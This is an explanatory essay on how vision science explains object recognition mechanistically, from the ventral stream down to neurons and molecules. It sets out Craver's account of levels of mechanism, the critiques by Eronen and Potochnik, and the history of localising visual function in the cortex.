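# Levels of mechanistic explanation in vision science: from brain systems and cortical areas to neurons and molecules

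## What does it mean to explain object recognition by its mechanism?

Object recognition is the ability to identify things by sight, such as a cup, a dog or a friend's face. Vision scientists explain this ability at several levels of detail. Some study pathways that run across the whole brain. Others study single areas of the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), networks of cells within an area, individual nerve cells, or the molecules that carry signals between cells. These explanations are mechanistic, meaning that they account for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how the parts work together. Philosophers of science disagree about how much such an explanation must include, and vision is a good test case for their answers because researchers have studied it at nearly every scale.

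### The phenomenon

Recognising objects is hard, even though it feels effortless. *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) attributes the difficulty to the invariance problem, which arises because one object can cast an almost endless number of different images on the eye. A car may be near or far, to the left or right, side-on or head-on, in sun or shade, alone on a road or hard to pick out in traffic, and a van and a sports car are both cars. Each of these changes alters the pattern of light and so the response of the cells in the eye. The visual system has to treat all these patterns as equivalent without confusing them with the patterns that other objects cast. If each object always produced the same image, an engineer could identify a nearly unlimited number of objects directly from the eye's responses. The paper does not count this as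 object recognition, and adds that machines already outperform people at it.

To make the problem manageable, vision scientists study core object recognition, which means recognising objects within the central 10 degrees of vision (roughly the width of a fist at arm's length) from a view of under 200 milliseconds. Kar and DiCarlo (2024) defend both limits in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*. People discriminate shapes best at the centre of gaze, and the part of the brain involved deals mostly with the central 10 degrees. The time limit matches how long the eyes rest on one spot between movements, and people categorise objects very accurately from even shorter glimpses.

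Reaction times support the same conclusion. DiCarlo and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys responded to single images in as little as 250 milliseconds and people in about 350. Those figures include the time needed to make the response, so recognition itself must take less than 200 milliseconds. Scalp electrodes pick up signals that reflect an object's category within 150 milliseconds.

In a typical test, an image appears briefly and the subject is immediately asked what it showed. The subject does not know which of eight or more kinds of object will come next and so cannot prepare for any one of them, which keeps the effects of attention roughly constant. Kar and DiCarlo acknowledge that the definition leaves out eye movements, long viewing and the combining of successive glances. These omissions matter because a mechanism is always the mechanism of something in particular. Brain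 circuits that steer the eyes contribute to everyday seeing, but they are not part of the mechanism here, because this kind of recognition is complete before the eyes move.

### The parts

When a neuron, or nerve cell, is at rest, the inside of its membrane is about 60 to 70 millivolts below the outside. When enough excitation arrives, ions (charged atoms) flow across the membrane, and the voltage quickly rises to about +35 millivolts and falls back. This brief pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the cell's output fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At a chemical synapse, the spike makes the first cell release neurotransmitter molecules, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell. Depending on the synapse, this makes the second cell more or less likely to fire a spike. Neurons receive most of these signals on dendrites, their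 branching input fibres.

Each neuron in the visual system responds selectively to a particular pattern in one region of the visual field. The pattern and region together make up the neuron's receptive field.

The route from eye to recognition begins in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. From there signals pass to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a cluster of cells in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and then mainly to V1, the primary visual cortex. V1 is the first of four areas that make up the ventral stream, the chain on which object recognition depends. The others are V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Kar and DiCarlo give these typical values for the central 10 degrees of vision:

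| Area | Receptive field size | Delay after the image appears | What drives many of its neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | about 1° | about 50 ms | edges and stripes at a particular tilt |
| V2 | about 2° | about 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | about 4° | about 70 ms | curved contours |
| IT | about 10° | about 90 ms | faces, bodies and other meaningful things |

The last column needs some caution because most of it comes from experiments with small sets of specially made images. When researchers show large numbers of natural images, the preferences of IT neurons are far more mixed. The four areas are successive stages of signal processing, not levels of mechanism.

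Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the rhesus macaque. This monkey is a fairly close relative of humans and recognises objects about as well as people do, and experimenters can record from its brain and disturb it in ways they cannot with a human brain. How directly the results apply to humans is a matter of some judgement. In 2012, DiCarlo and his co-authors still described the human counterpart of monkey IT as not well established, though they named a likely candidate. In 2024, Kar and DiCarlo expected an accurate model of the monkey's system to generalise readily.

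### Explaining, predicting and describing

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Most of the recent philosophical debate starts from this definition. The paper's example is the chemical synapse, whose entities include the two cells, the neurotransmitter and the receptors, and whose activities are releasing, diffusing, binding and changing the voltage. Organisation also matters, because the cells must lie close enough together for the molecules to cross, and the steps must come in the right order and at the right speed.

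Object recognition starts with a pattern of light on the retina and finishes with a report such as "dog". A full description of the mechanism would cover every step between them. Machamer and colleagues use the diagram A → B → C to illustrate this. The diagram is explanatory if we know which activity each arrow stands for, and any arrow whose activity nobody can name leaves a hole in the explanation. They call a description with such holes a sketch. By that standard, a chart with arrows from V1 to V2 to V4 to IT is a sketch with little detail.

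Later philosophers relaxed the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), the version now in wide use requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. It no longer requires regularity, so a mechanism may work just once. Some mechanisms are responsible for a phenomenon because they produce it, as a process produces its end result. Others make up the phenomenon, as the workings of a cell's parts make up what the whole cell does.

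Describing a phenomenon and predicting it are both easier than explaining it. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power only describes the effect again. Prediction can also fail to explain, though less obviously, and Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives examples. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets, but nobody now thinks it explains why they move. A machine built from Tinkertoys can play noughts and crosses without losing, but its gears do not explain how people play.

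Craver's main example is the set of equations for the spike that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, based on measurements of a giant nerve fibre in the squid. The equations reproduce the spike's shape, threshold and speed. Three of their variables govern how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane from moment to moment. Hodgkin and Huxley chose these variables to fit their data, and they warned that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour just as well. They did not know what physically changed in the membrane. Later researchers found that the changes came from channels, proteins that open and close to let particular ions through. Craver argues that no one could explain the spike until then, though he grants that the equations, together with what physiologists already knew about ions and membranes, were a partial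 explanation. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* replies that the model explains the behaviour of the whole cell by deliberately leaving out molecular detail.

Craver gives a practical reason to want an explanation even when predictions are good. People who have one can work out what would happen under a wider range of changes, including changes to the system's internal parts, and so have more control over it. Someone who knows only the system's usual behavior won't know what to expect when a part breaks.

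Craver also warns about words that can hide gaps in an explanation, including "encode", "process" and "represent", which are all very common in writing about vision. "IT encodes object identity" may summarise detailed findings, or it may mean only that something unknown happens in IT, after which the animal can tell a dog from a bird.

### Four models of one ability

Kar and DiCarlo use a thought experiment to examine how much of the mechanism a model must contain. They imagine four models of object recognition, each including more of the brain than the one before.

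The first hypothetical program takes any retinal image and a statement of the task, and outputs exactly the report a person would give, even for images nobody has tried before. This is a type i model. Kar and DiCarlo guess that most neuroscientists, themselves included, would not accept its source code as a satisfactory explanation of the mechanism. They don't argue the point at length, but Craver's cases provide a reason. The program might compute its answers by steps very different from the brain's, just as a slide rule multiplies differently from a person multiplying in their head. It could predict what people would report after any change to the image, such as making the dog smaller or putting it in shadow, but not what they would report after damage to V4, because nothing in the program corresponds to V4.

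The program is still worth keeping. Kar and DiCarlo say that any model which takes in images and accurately predicts primates' recognition behaviour would be a potential causal understanding of core object recognition, and they strongly oppose the view that neuroscience can do without such models. Type i lacks the neural part of the explanation, though some people might not need it. DiCarlo and colleagues remarked that computer vision researchers could be content with a system that performs as well as human sight "even if it looked nothing like the real brain".

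A type ii model has internal modules, each of which behaves like a particular visual area and occupies the same place in the chain. Its V1 module becomes active slightly before its V2 module, as in the brain. Kar and DiCarlo say that such a model is "at least slightly engaged" with the question of mechanism, whatever its accuracy. It is also the first of the four types to meet David Kaplan and Carl Craver's condition for explanatory models in neuroscience. The condition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the model's variables must correspond to components or other features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables to causal relations. Researchers can remove the V4 module and compare the result with what happens to a monkey whose V4 is disabled. But the code inside each module may still be anything.

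In a type iii model, the modules consist of simplified simulated neurons connected to simulated neurons in the other areas. A researcher can compare the response of a unit in the model's IT with the spikes of a recorded IT cell. For Kar and DiCarlo, this makes the model a hypothesis about the mechanism and not only an algorithm. They place today's leading models here, which are deep neural networks, layered artificial networks whose connection weights are set by training. A sidebar in the same article, however, limits the present match between model and brain to type ii, since it treats each layer as a collection of neurons from one area and leaves their connections unspecified. The two statements are hard to reconcile. A layer can contain thousands of units without being wired like any cortex, so how much credit such a model deserves depends on whether one asks only for simulated neurons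 or also for wiring that matches the brain's.

A type iv model adds the layers of the cortex and their connections, cell types that differ in shape and gene expression, the workings of synapses, and dendrites whose electrical behaviour experimenters have verified. If anyone could build one, it would allow a new kind of prediction about which changes in perception would and would not follow from a given molecular intervention, such as a drug that acts on one type of receptor. Kar and DiCarlo call this bridge from molecules to minds a guiding dream of their field.

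All four are models, and it helps to distinguish a model from the mechanism in the brain. Hochstein urges this distinction for the whole philosophical debate in *Mechanistic Mayhem*. A monkey's brain has ion channels whether or not a model of it includes them. Moving from type i to type iv changes how much of the mechanism the model represents, but whether that makes it a better explanation is a separate question.

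### The thesis

Brain science was arranged by scale before this ladder was proposed. In 1988 the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski ordered the nervous system's levels of organisation by size. They started with molecules, at around an ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), followed by synapses at a thousandth of a millimetre, neurons at a tenth of a millimetre, networks at a millimetre, maps at a centimetre and systems at ten centimetres, with the whole central nervous system at the top. Kar and DiCarlo use five of these levels: systems, areas or maps, networks, neurons and molecules. They don't give synapses a separate level, but use the synapse to illustrate the molecular level.

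Their four types of model correspond only loosely to these levels. Type i includes none of them, type ii adds systems and areas, type iii adds neurons and some of their connections, and type iv adds most of what remains. They end the levels at molecules and biophysics because, they say, the field already agrees on what a mechanism is there. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out". Every field accepts some parts and activities as basic and does not try to explain them further, and neurobiologists rarely go below molecules to quantum physics. Even the most detailed model therefore ends where a research community has chosen to stop, and that stopping point can change.

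Kar and DiCarlo conclude that there is no single set of mechanisms to find, since a capacity like object recognition "can be explained at increasing levels of mechanistic detail". Few would dispute this. They also draw a much stronger conclusion, that a thorough mechanistic understanding "should gradually incorporate all levels" in a model. This does not follow from the first, because an explanation that can be extended down to the synapse may be complete without going that far. Kaplan and Craver's condition requires only some of the mechanism's details, and a type ii model can already meet it.

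DiCarlo had earlier held a less demanding view. In 2012, he and his colleagues wrote that a phenomenon at one level is best explained by mechanisms one level below. Recognition behaviour, for instance, would be explained by the pattern of spikes across IT, and that pattern by the connections between neurons and events inside them. But they added that in practice scientists do not need to understand every level and every link fully, only well enough to achieve the aim of the research, such as building a machine that sees, designing a visual prosthesis or repairing a damaged circuit. The stronger claim, that a thorough account has to include every level, should be tested against what each level has so far explained about seeing.

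## What makes one level lower than another?

The demand that a model incorporate every level makes sense only if we can tell what the levels are, and vision scientists use the word "level" in more than one sense. They call V1 a low-level area and IT a high-level one because signals reach V1 earlier. They also say that a neuron is at a lower level than the area that contains it, because the neuron is part of that area. Confusing these two senses can lead someone to mistake a description of what V1 sends to IT for an explanation of how IT works.

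In *Levels*, Craver proposes three questions to ask about any use of the word "level": what kinds of thing are being ranked, what makes one item higher or lower than another, and what puts two items at the same level. The answers differ a good deal from one use to the next.

| Kind of level | What it ranks | What makes one item higher | What puts two items at the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | objects | being larger | being of similar size |
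| Fields of science | disciplines and their theories | roughly, studying wholes whose parts another field studies | no precise answer |
| Control | agents or systems | directing the other | having equal authority |
| Processing | units such as brain areas | coming later in the flow of signals | having the same place in the flow |
| Mechanism | the activities of wholes and of their parts | having the other as a working part | nothing, except that neither is a part of the other |

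The word "level" has other uses too. For instance, the vision scientist David Marr's three levels are three ways of describing the same system.

### Size and the layers of science

The easiest way to order levels is by size, as Churchland and Sejnowski did. This ordering covers everything in nature, so a cell in V1 and a kidney cell of similar size are at the same level. But size doesn't show which things work together. Although a red blood cell passing through IT is far smaller than IT, studying it wouldn't explain how IT distinguishes a face from a cup.

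In 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms and social groups. The things in each layer are made of things from the layer below, and each layer has its own science. Eronen (2015) explains in *Levels of Organization* that Oppenheim and Putnam hoped science would one day form a single whole, but a direct reduction of psychology to physics seemed implausible. The layers allowed the reduction to go in steps, from psychology to biology, biology to chemistry, and chemistry to physics.

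But sciences and layers don't correspond one to one. Several sciences can share a layer. Craver compares Camillo Golgi, who stained brain cells with silver to see their shape, with Hodgkin, who worked on the squid's nerve fibre. Both studied cells, but they would have given quite different lists of a cell's parts. One science can also span several layers. Vision research routinely does, since one project may measure a monkey's choices, record from its neurons and block a receptor with a drug. The layers also have gaps. Craver mentions ocular dominance columns, strips of V1 whose cells favour one eye. A column is bigger than a cell and much smaller than an organism, and it fits none of the six layers.

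In 1976 the philosopher William Wimsatt proposed a more realistic picture, in which levels form a tree rather than a stack. The tree starts from subatomic particles and splits into branches for stars and planets, for ecology and for human society, because different wholes have different parts. Near the top, where biology meets psychology, the branches tangle into what Wimsatt called a thicket.

Wimsatt drew a second diagram, in which levels look like waves. It plots how regular and predictable things are against their size. Wimsatt conjectured that regularity peaks at certain sizes, very sharply for single atoms and more gently for larger things, and that each peak is a level. Most causes and forces would then operate between things of roughly the same size.

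The tree and the waves give different orderings. Large animals sit further along the size axis than small ones, but they are not made of small animals. Craver adds that nobody has tested the wave hypothesis and that exceptions are easy to find, such as planets holding molecules in their atmospheres and a five-millimetre louse clinging to a thirteen-metre whale. Causes might still turn out to cluster at certain sizes, but that wouldn't show which things are parts of which.

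### Earlier is not lower

Levels of control and levels of processing are both causal orderings. In levels of control, the higher thing directs the lower, as a major gives orders to a corporal. Psychologists mean the same relation when they speak of "executive" functions in the brain. It doesn't depend on size, since a sauropod's tiny brain directed an enormous body. In levels of processing, one unit is higher than another if it comes later in the flow of signals. Craver's example is the early visual system, from the retina to V1 (leaving aside the signals that travel back).

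In both orderings the two items are separate, so the corporal is not part of the major and V1 is not part of IT. V1 also responds before IT does, which leaves time for V1 to affect IT. If an experimenter silences V1 and the activity in IT then changes, silencing V1 caused the change.

A neuron in V1 is part of V1, and its firing is part of what V1 is doing at that moment. If an experimenter silenced every neuron in V1, the neurons' silence would be V1's silence, rather than a cause of it some milliseconds later.

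Craver thinks it misleading to speak of causation between a mechanism and its own parts, because on most accounts a cause must be distinct from its effect, and a whole process is not distinct from a portion of itself. He quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who remarked that speaking a whole sentence does not cause one to speak its first half. In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel argue that claims about causes crossing levels can always be restated as a combination of ordinary causation and the relation of parts to the whole they make up. In one of their examples, light-sensitive pigment in the cone cells does not cause the eye to turn light into neural signals, because what happens to the pigment is part of how the eye does it.

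It is still natural to say that events in the retina cause recognition. Craver's explanation is that people use one word for both a process and its result. If "recognition" means the monkey's final choice of "face", events in the retina are among its causes. If it means the whole process from the arrival of the image to the choice, those events are its first stage.

The distinction affects what a finding can explain. Knowing exactly which signals V1 passes forward would explain something about the input to later areas, but not how neurons in IT turn the signals they receive into a response that separates faces from cups. Explaining that requires studying IT's own parts and their organisation.

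### From a face to a receptor

Levels of mechanism rank activities, not the objects themselves. Craver defines the activity of a component X as being at a lower level than the activity of a system S if and only if X's activity is a relevant part, in space and time, of S's activity. "Relevant" means that it contributes to S's activity. As a working rule, Craver says that each part is necessary but not sufficient within a set of parts that together suffice for the phenomenon, though another set might also have sufficed.

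When a monkey sees a photograph for a tenth of a second and correctly picks "face" from a set of options, the top level is the whole process, from image to choice.

The response of inferotemporal cortex (IT) is one level below a monkey's recognition of objects because it occurs in the monkey's brain during recognition, and recognition depends on it.

IT contains clusters of neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. The activity of such a cluster is part of IT's response and helps make the response to a face different from the response to a cup, so it also passes the test for being at a lower level.

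A single neuron firing in the cluster may contribute only slightly, and on another occasion the cluster might do as well without it. Craver's working rule allows for this, because a part may be necessary to the collection of parts that did the job this time even though other collections could have done it.

A receptor protein on one of the neuron's dendrites binds the neurotransmitter glutamate and opens a channel that lets in positive ions. The channel's opening is a small part of the process that makes the neuron fire, so it belongs one level below the neuron.

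The test does not place the synapse between the neuron and the receptor, although an ordering by size would. Craver points out that a synapse consists of a piece of one cell, a piece of another and the gap between them. It is therefore neither a cell nor a part of a cell. If both cells belong to the cluster, the synapse is a working part of the cluster but not of either neuron, though it is much smaller than both. The receptor is a part of both the synapse and the receiving neuron, so two chains of parts lead from the cluster to the receptor, one through the synapse and one through the neuron.

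V1 and IT are both at a lower level than recognition because they are working parts of that process. Neither is at a lower level than the other, because V1 lies outside IT and does its work earlier.

A blood vessel in IT lies inside the area, and the neurons would die without it, yet few people would include it in the mechanism for recognising faces. Size and position can't distinguish a working part of the mechanism from something that only keeps the system alive. Experiments are needed to tell them apart, and philosophers call the problem of deciding which experiments suffice "constitutive relevance".

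Each step must also contribute to the same phenomenon. Craver imagines a pool player named Eric who is part of a championship team. Eric's hair is part of Eric but not part of the team, so the chain seems to break. It holds if we start from something the team does, such as winning, and include only what contributes to it. The movement of Eric's arm contributes to the shot, and the shot to the victory, but his hair contributes to neither. Similarly, the receptor counts as a part of recognising the face only because its opening contributes to the neuron's firing on that occasion, and the firing to the recognition.

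Organisation is the remaining ingredient. Some properties of a whole, such as mass, are sums of the properties of its parts, but others depend on how the parts are organised. Craver imagines rearranging all the cells of a hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, into a bust of the Dalai Lama. The mass would stay the same, but the ability to process information would be lost. Likewise, if the cells of IT were rearranged at random, it would keep its mass but lose its capacity for recognition.

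### Why levels of mechanism are local

A neuron in V1 is at a lower level than the V1 it belongs to. It is not at a lower level than IT, even though it is thousands of times smaller, because it is not part of IT. Craver warns against generalizing from one cell and the organ it serves to the claim that cells in general are at a lower level than organs. That claim would reintroduce Oppenheim and Putnam's layers.

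There is no substantive answer to whether a cell in the retina and a cell in IT are at the same level. Both take part in recognising a face, and neither is a part of the other. Craver allows that they are at the same level in the very weak sense that they are not at different levels. But the same is true of the retinal cell and a receptor inside the IT cell. By this standard, the retinal cell is at the same level as both the IT cell and the receptor, even though the receptor is at a lower level than the IT cell. This would be a contradiction if levels worked like heights or sizes, but here it shows that "same level" carries no information.

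Even the weak relation depends on which phenomenon is being explained. If the phenomenon is how the retina turns light into electrical signals, the IT cell is not part of the mechanism, so the question of which is at a lower level has no answer.

### Is anything left for the word "level" to do?

Eronen thinks this difficulty is fatal. Craver proposed in a 2007 book that two things are at the same level if they are components of the same mechanism and neither is a component of the other. Eronen tests this proposal on the retina, where rods and cones turn light into electrical signals. Neither kind of cell is part of the other, so a rod and a cone are at the same level, as one would expect. But a sodium channel in the rod is also a component of the retina's mechanism by Craver's own criterion, because blocking the channel changes how the retina responds to light, and shining light on the retina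 changes what the channel does. The channel is not part of the cone, so the cone is at the same level as both the rod and the rod's channel. Almost everything in the mechanism then ends up at one level.

One could reply that only direct components count, meaning those that are not components of any other component. This puts the channel below the rod, as it should. But a channel in a rod and a channel of exactly the same kind in a cone can then no longer be at the same level, because they are direct components of different cells. The single "molecular level" of the textbooks becomes as many separate levels as there are kinds of cell.

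Eronen concludes that levels of mechanism are only a matter of composition, the relation of parts to wholes. Scale captures the differences that matter when composition doesn't. For example, a rod releases glutamate and acts on a bipolar cell, the next cell in line. Glutamate and the bipolar cell differ in size and speed, which can be measured without mentioning levels. Composition doesn't capture this difference, because glutamate is not part of the bipolar cell. Eronen wants to keep composition and scale separate because they often don't correspond. The direct components of a rod's mechanism, for instance, range in size from its whole outer segment to single ions.

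Eronen also doubts that neuroscientists need the word "level". A search of ten years of *The Journal of Neuroscience* found the phrase "cellular level" in 572 of about 16,500 papers, or under 3.5 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the argument about rods and cones, because scientists can rely on a structure of parts within parts without using the philosophers' name for it.

Craver accepts most of the argument but denies that it is a problem. In *Mechanisms and Emergence* (2015), he counts the lack of a satisfying answer about when two things are at the same level as one of the main lessons of thinking clearly about mechanisms, because it shows what is misleading about the picture of layers that stretch across nature. Researchers may still group things by size or by the instruments that detect them, provided they realise that these groups are not levels of mechanism.

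Eronen anticipated this reply and objects that an account on which things can be at different levels but never at the same one is hardly an account of levels. That seems a fair point about the word, since the metaphor comes from the floors of a building, and many things can stand on the same floor. But it does not affect the relation itself, because nothing in the example of the face would change if "a working part of" replaced "at a lower level than" throughout.

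### Nests without levels

People have defined levels by composition, size, speed, mechanism, realisation (the relation of a property to whatever underlies it) and how abstract a description is. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels* (2021), Angela Potochnik argues more broadly that these orderings agree only in some cases, so it matters which one a speaker means. A large animal and a speck of waste are both parts of one ecosystem, so parts of the same whole can differ greatly in size. A joint in an old lead pipe deforms over many years, whereas the city's much larger water system may fail in a day, so larger things do not always change more slowly.

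Potochnik finds that each of these relations can order things within a single system, but none can establish how the ranks in one system correspond to the ranks in another. She calls the results nests rather than levels. In *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, Potochnik and McGill (2012) suggest the most promising substitute she discusses, which is to look for the scales at which particular causes dominate. The spread of a species, for example, depends on chance over a few metres, on other species over about a kilometre, on habitat over tens or hundreds of kilometres and on climate across a continent. These "quasi-levels" apply to one phenomenon at a time, and a researcher has to discover the causes before drawing the boundaries.

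Potochnik disagrees with philosophers who would keep "level" as a loose but useful term, much as biologists keep "gene". Biologists have built a great deal on the concept of a gene, but she finds no research in which talk of levels does more than talk of parts and wholes would. She also thinks talk of levels is harmful because it leads people to expect self-contained systems and overlook outside influences. *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* (2022), a conference talk, likewise recommends dropping the word from all but the narrowest uses. The philosopher John Bickle also wants a "levels-less" neuroscience, for reasons that belong to the debate about reduction.

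In *Defending Levels* (2022), a talk at the same conference, Craver describes this as an over-reaction to a real problem. The mismatch between different kinds of level is a reason to distinguish them rather than give them all up. Craver distinguishes three kinds: levels of organisation, for explaining phenomena; levels of description, such as Marr's; and clusters of research around things of a certain size. Craver doubts the usefulness of the last. In 2025 Craver published a further defence, "Defending levels by trading waves for trees". The title seems to refer to Wimsatt's two diagrams. Trading waves for trees would mean giving up the idea that nature bunches together at certain sizes, while keeping the branching structure of wholes and parts.

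That trade resolves the complaint that the orderings disagree, because only one ordering is left. It does not resolve the complaint that the result is a set of nests, but Craver and Potochnik barely disagree about that. Craver's levels of mechanism are nests, as he nearly says himself when he calls them local, and Potochnik grants that composition matters to many scientific projects. They still disagree about whether the word "level" helps or misleads, and Potochnik has a point about vision science. Researchers who speak of "the molecular level" of the visual system usually mean events of a certain size anywhere between the retina and IT. Calling that a level, rather than a scale, suggests a unity among those events that nobody has shown.

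### Do levels depend on what we want to explain?

Craver holds that a system's function depends in part on the perspective of whoever is explaining it, rather than simply existing in nature. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that this view is incompatible with his belief that levels are real. According to the paper, the function we assign to a system determines which causal interactions matter. If we decide that the heart is for pumping, for example, its muscles matter and its sound does not. Causation does not run between levels, so things that interact causally must be at the same level. Once we know which things share a level, the rest of the hierarchy follows. So if functions depend on perspective, levels do too.

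The paper's test case involves two ways in which neurons affect each other. In ordinary transmission, neuron A releases neurotransmitter and neuron B responds. The two interact, so they are at the same level. In ephaptic coupling, a group of neurons produces an electric field that alters the firing of another neuron without a synapse. Suppose that B belongs to the group and A is the neuron that the field affects. The field is at the same level as A, because it acts on A, but at a higher level than the neurons that make it up, including B. A and B are therefore at the same level when explaining synapses, but at different levels when explaining the field.

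Ephaptic coupling does occur. The paper cites an experiment in which slow waves of activity crossed a cut in hippocampal tissue, where no synapse could have carried them. But it is unsettled whether ephaptic coupling does anything important in a healthy brain. Someone who believes that natural selection gives parts their real functions could therefore reply that synaptic transmission has a real function and ephaptic coupling does not. Craver cannot give that reply, because it conflicts with his view of functions.

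Craver could give a better reply, because the argument depends on a strong notion of sameness of level that he rejects. On his definition, B is lower than the group it belongs to. Neither A nor B is part of the other, so they are not at different levels in either explanation. The conflict appears only if one reasons that A is level with the field and B is below the field, so B must be below A. This inference is valid for heights but not for working parts, as the example of the retinal cell and the receptor showed. One may also doubt that the field is made up of neurons, since it is at least as natural to say that neurons cause it.

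The objection does establish the more modest point that a mechanism has no uniquely correct number of levels. Craver largely concedes this, because people can draw a mechanism's boundaries in several equally good ways. Where they draw them depends on their techniques, their background theories and how they describe the phenomenon. One researcher may go straight from IT to single neurons, while another counts the cluster in between as a level. Investigators also choose which phenomenon to explain. But once someone has chosen to explain how a monkey recognises a face, whether a certain receptor contributes depends on the monkey's brain, not on anyone's interests.

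Kar and DiCarlo's five levels (systems, areas, networks, neurons and molecules) are a reasonable list of the sizes at which vision scientists work. As a list of levels of mechanism, it is provisional, because only research on a given phenomenon can show which working parts it has and how many steps lie between the top and the bottom. A requirement to incorporate all the levels therefore can't mean covering the same five for every visual ability.

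## What is explained by identifying pathways and cortical areas?

Vision scientists looking for the parts of the brain responsible for recognition began with large ones. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described the usual procedure as decomposition and localisation. Bechtel explains both terms in *The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*. Structural decomposition divides a mechanism into parts, such as V1 and IT, while functional decomposition divides what it does into simpler operations, such as finding edges. Localisation links an operation to the part that carries it out.

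Researchers should localise operations rather than whole tasks. Bechtel quotes two brain-imaging researchers, Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez, who wrote in 1993 that there is no "tennis forehand area" to discover, because even a simple task draws on many areas. In practice, researchers usually begin by assigning a whole task to one area. Bechtel thinks this can still be useful, because finding that other areas also matter gives them a reason to split the task into operations, as happened in vision research.

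### Where in the brain is sight?

In the 1870s and 1880s, physiologists disagreed about which part of the cortex is responsible for sight. The neurologist David Ferrier argued for the angular gyrus, a fold in the parietal lobe, towards the upper back of the brain, while Hermann Munk argued for the occipital lobe, at the very back. Both made lesions (local damage) in animals' brains and observed which abilities the animals lost. *An Exemplar Neural Mechanism*, a lecture by Bechtel, recounts the dispute. Ferrier reported that monkeys went blind when he destroyed the angular gyrus on both sides, whereas large occipital lesions did them little harm. He also found that a mild electric current in the angular gyrus made a monkey's eyes turn to the opposite side. Munk found that occipital lesions impaired sight in several species.

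Munk was right that vision depends on the occipital lobe. Ferrier's lesions of the angular gyrus impaired sight because they were deep enough to sever the fibres running from the thalamus to the occipital lobe. His occipital lesions left some of the visual cortex in place, so the animals could still see. The eye movements may have been a clue to another function of the parietal lobe, since researchers in the 1970s found parietal cells whose activity accompanies eye movements.

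Nobody knew about the severed fibres at the time. By the 1890s researchers had settled on the striate cortex, now called V1, because anatomists had traced the route from the eye through the thalamus to the occipital lobe and evidence had accumulated from patients and animals with occipital damage. Bechtel warns against calling Ferrier careless, because standards for such operations emerged from disputes like this one. But all lesion evidence has the weakness that misled him. If damage to a region abolishes an ability, the ability depended on something in that region, but this may be only fibres passing through it.

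The next step was to divide V1 itself. In 1893 Salomon Henschen noticed that damage to different parts of the occipital lobe blinded patients in different parts of the visual field. He inferred that the cortex contains a map of the retina, but drew the map backwards. Tatsuji Inouye had more precise evidence from 29 people wounded in the Russo-Japanese War, in which new Russian bullets left small, well-defined wounds. He worked out that the centre of the visual field projects to the rear of the occipital lobe and the edges to the front. Gordon Holmes produced a more detailed map from casualties of the First World War. With these maps, a doctor could predict where in the visual field a wound would leave a blind patch. But the maps did not show what the cortex does with the signals that reach each point.

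### From one visual area to many

By the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells in V1 respond to edges and bars. Recognising a cup takes more than detecting its edges, so further processing had to happen elsewhere. But the influential psychologist Karl Lashley had argued in 1950 that no other part of the cortex had a specifically visual role. He thought the cortex beyond the primary sensory and motor areas worked as a whole, and that the harm from a lesion depended on how much tissue it destroyed rather than where. The lack of any known map of the visual field outside V1 seemed to support this view.

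In 1964 Alan Cowey found a second visual area in the strip of cortex next to V1, now called V2. Hubel and Wiesel soon confirmed it and found a third. Semir Zeki then made small lesions in the known areas and followed the dying fibres to their targets, which led him to V4. He recorded from single cells there and found that they responded strongly to particular colours. In another area, V5 or MT, most cells responded to movement in a particular direction. In 1983 Josef Zihl and his colleagues described a patient who could no longer see motion after damage to blood vessels in the brain, so that coffee pouring into a cup looked frozen, like a glacier.

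Evidence about the temporal lobe, which includes IT, was much older. In 1888 Edward Schäfer removed most of the temporal lobes from monkeys to test a claim about hearing. The monkeys could still see, but they examined familiar objects as if for the first time, and did the same again a few minutes later. Few people noticed until Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy reported a similar condition in the late 1930s. In 1954 Mortimer Mishkin and Karl Pribram traced the visual part of the condition to IT.

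Mishkin's 1966 experiment tested a connection between brain areas as well as the areas themselves. He removed V1 from one side of a monkey's brain and IT from the other, then cut the fibres that join the two halves. The monkey still had one V1 and one IT, but no signal could cross from one to the other. Its visual learning and memory were impaired. IT therefore depends on input from earlier visual areas, which a lesion of IT alone could not have shown.

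### Two pathways

In 1982, Leslie Ungerleider and Mishkin organised these findings by proposing that signals leave the early visual areas along two routes, a ventral route down into the temporal lobe for identifying objects and a dorsal route up into the parietal lobe for locating them. *Varieties of imagery and perception* describes their main experiment, in which monkeys earned food by choosing either the correct shape or the food container closer to a landmark. After damage to IT on both sides, the monkeys had severe difficulty with shapes but not with locations. Parietal damage had the opposite effect.

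Researchers call this pattern a double dissociation. The parietal result makes it hard to argue that both tasks use the same machinery and that telling shapes apart demands more of it. If the experimenters had damaged only IT, that explanation would have remained possible.

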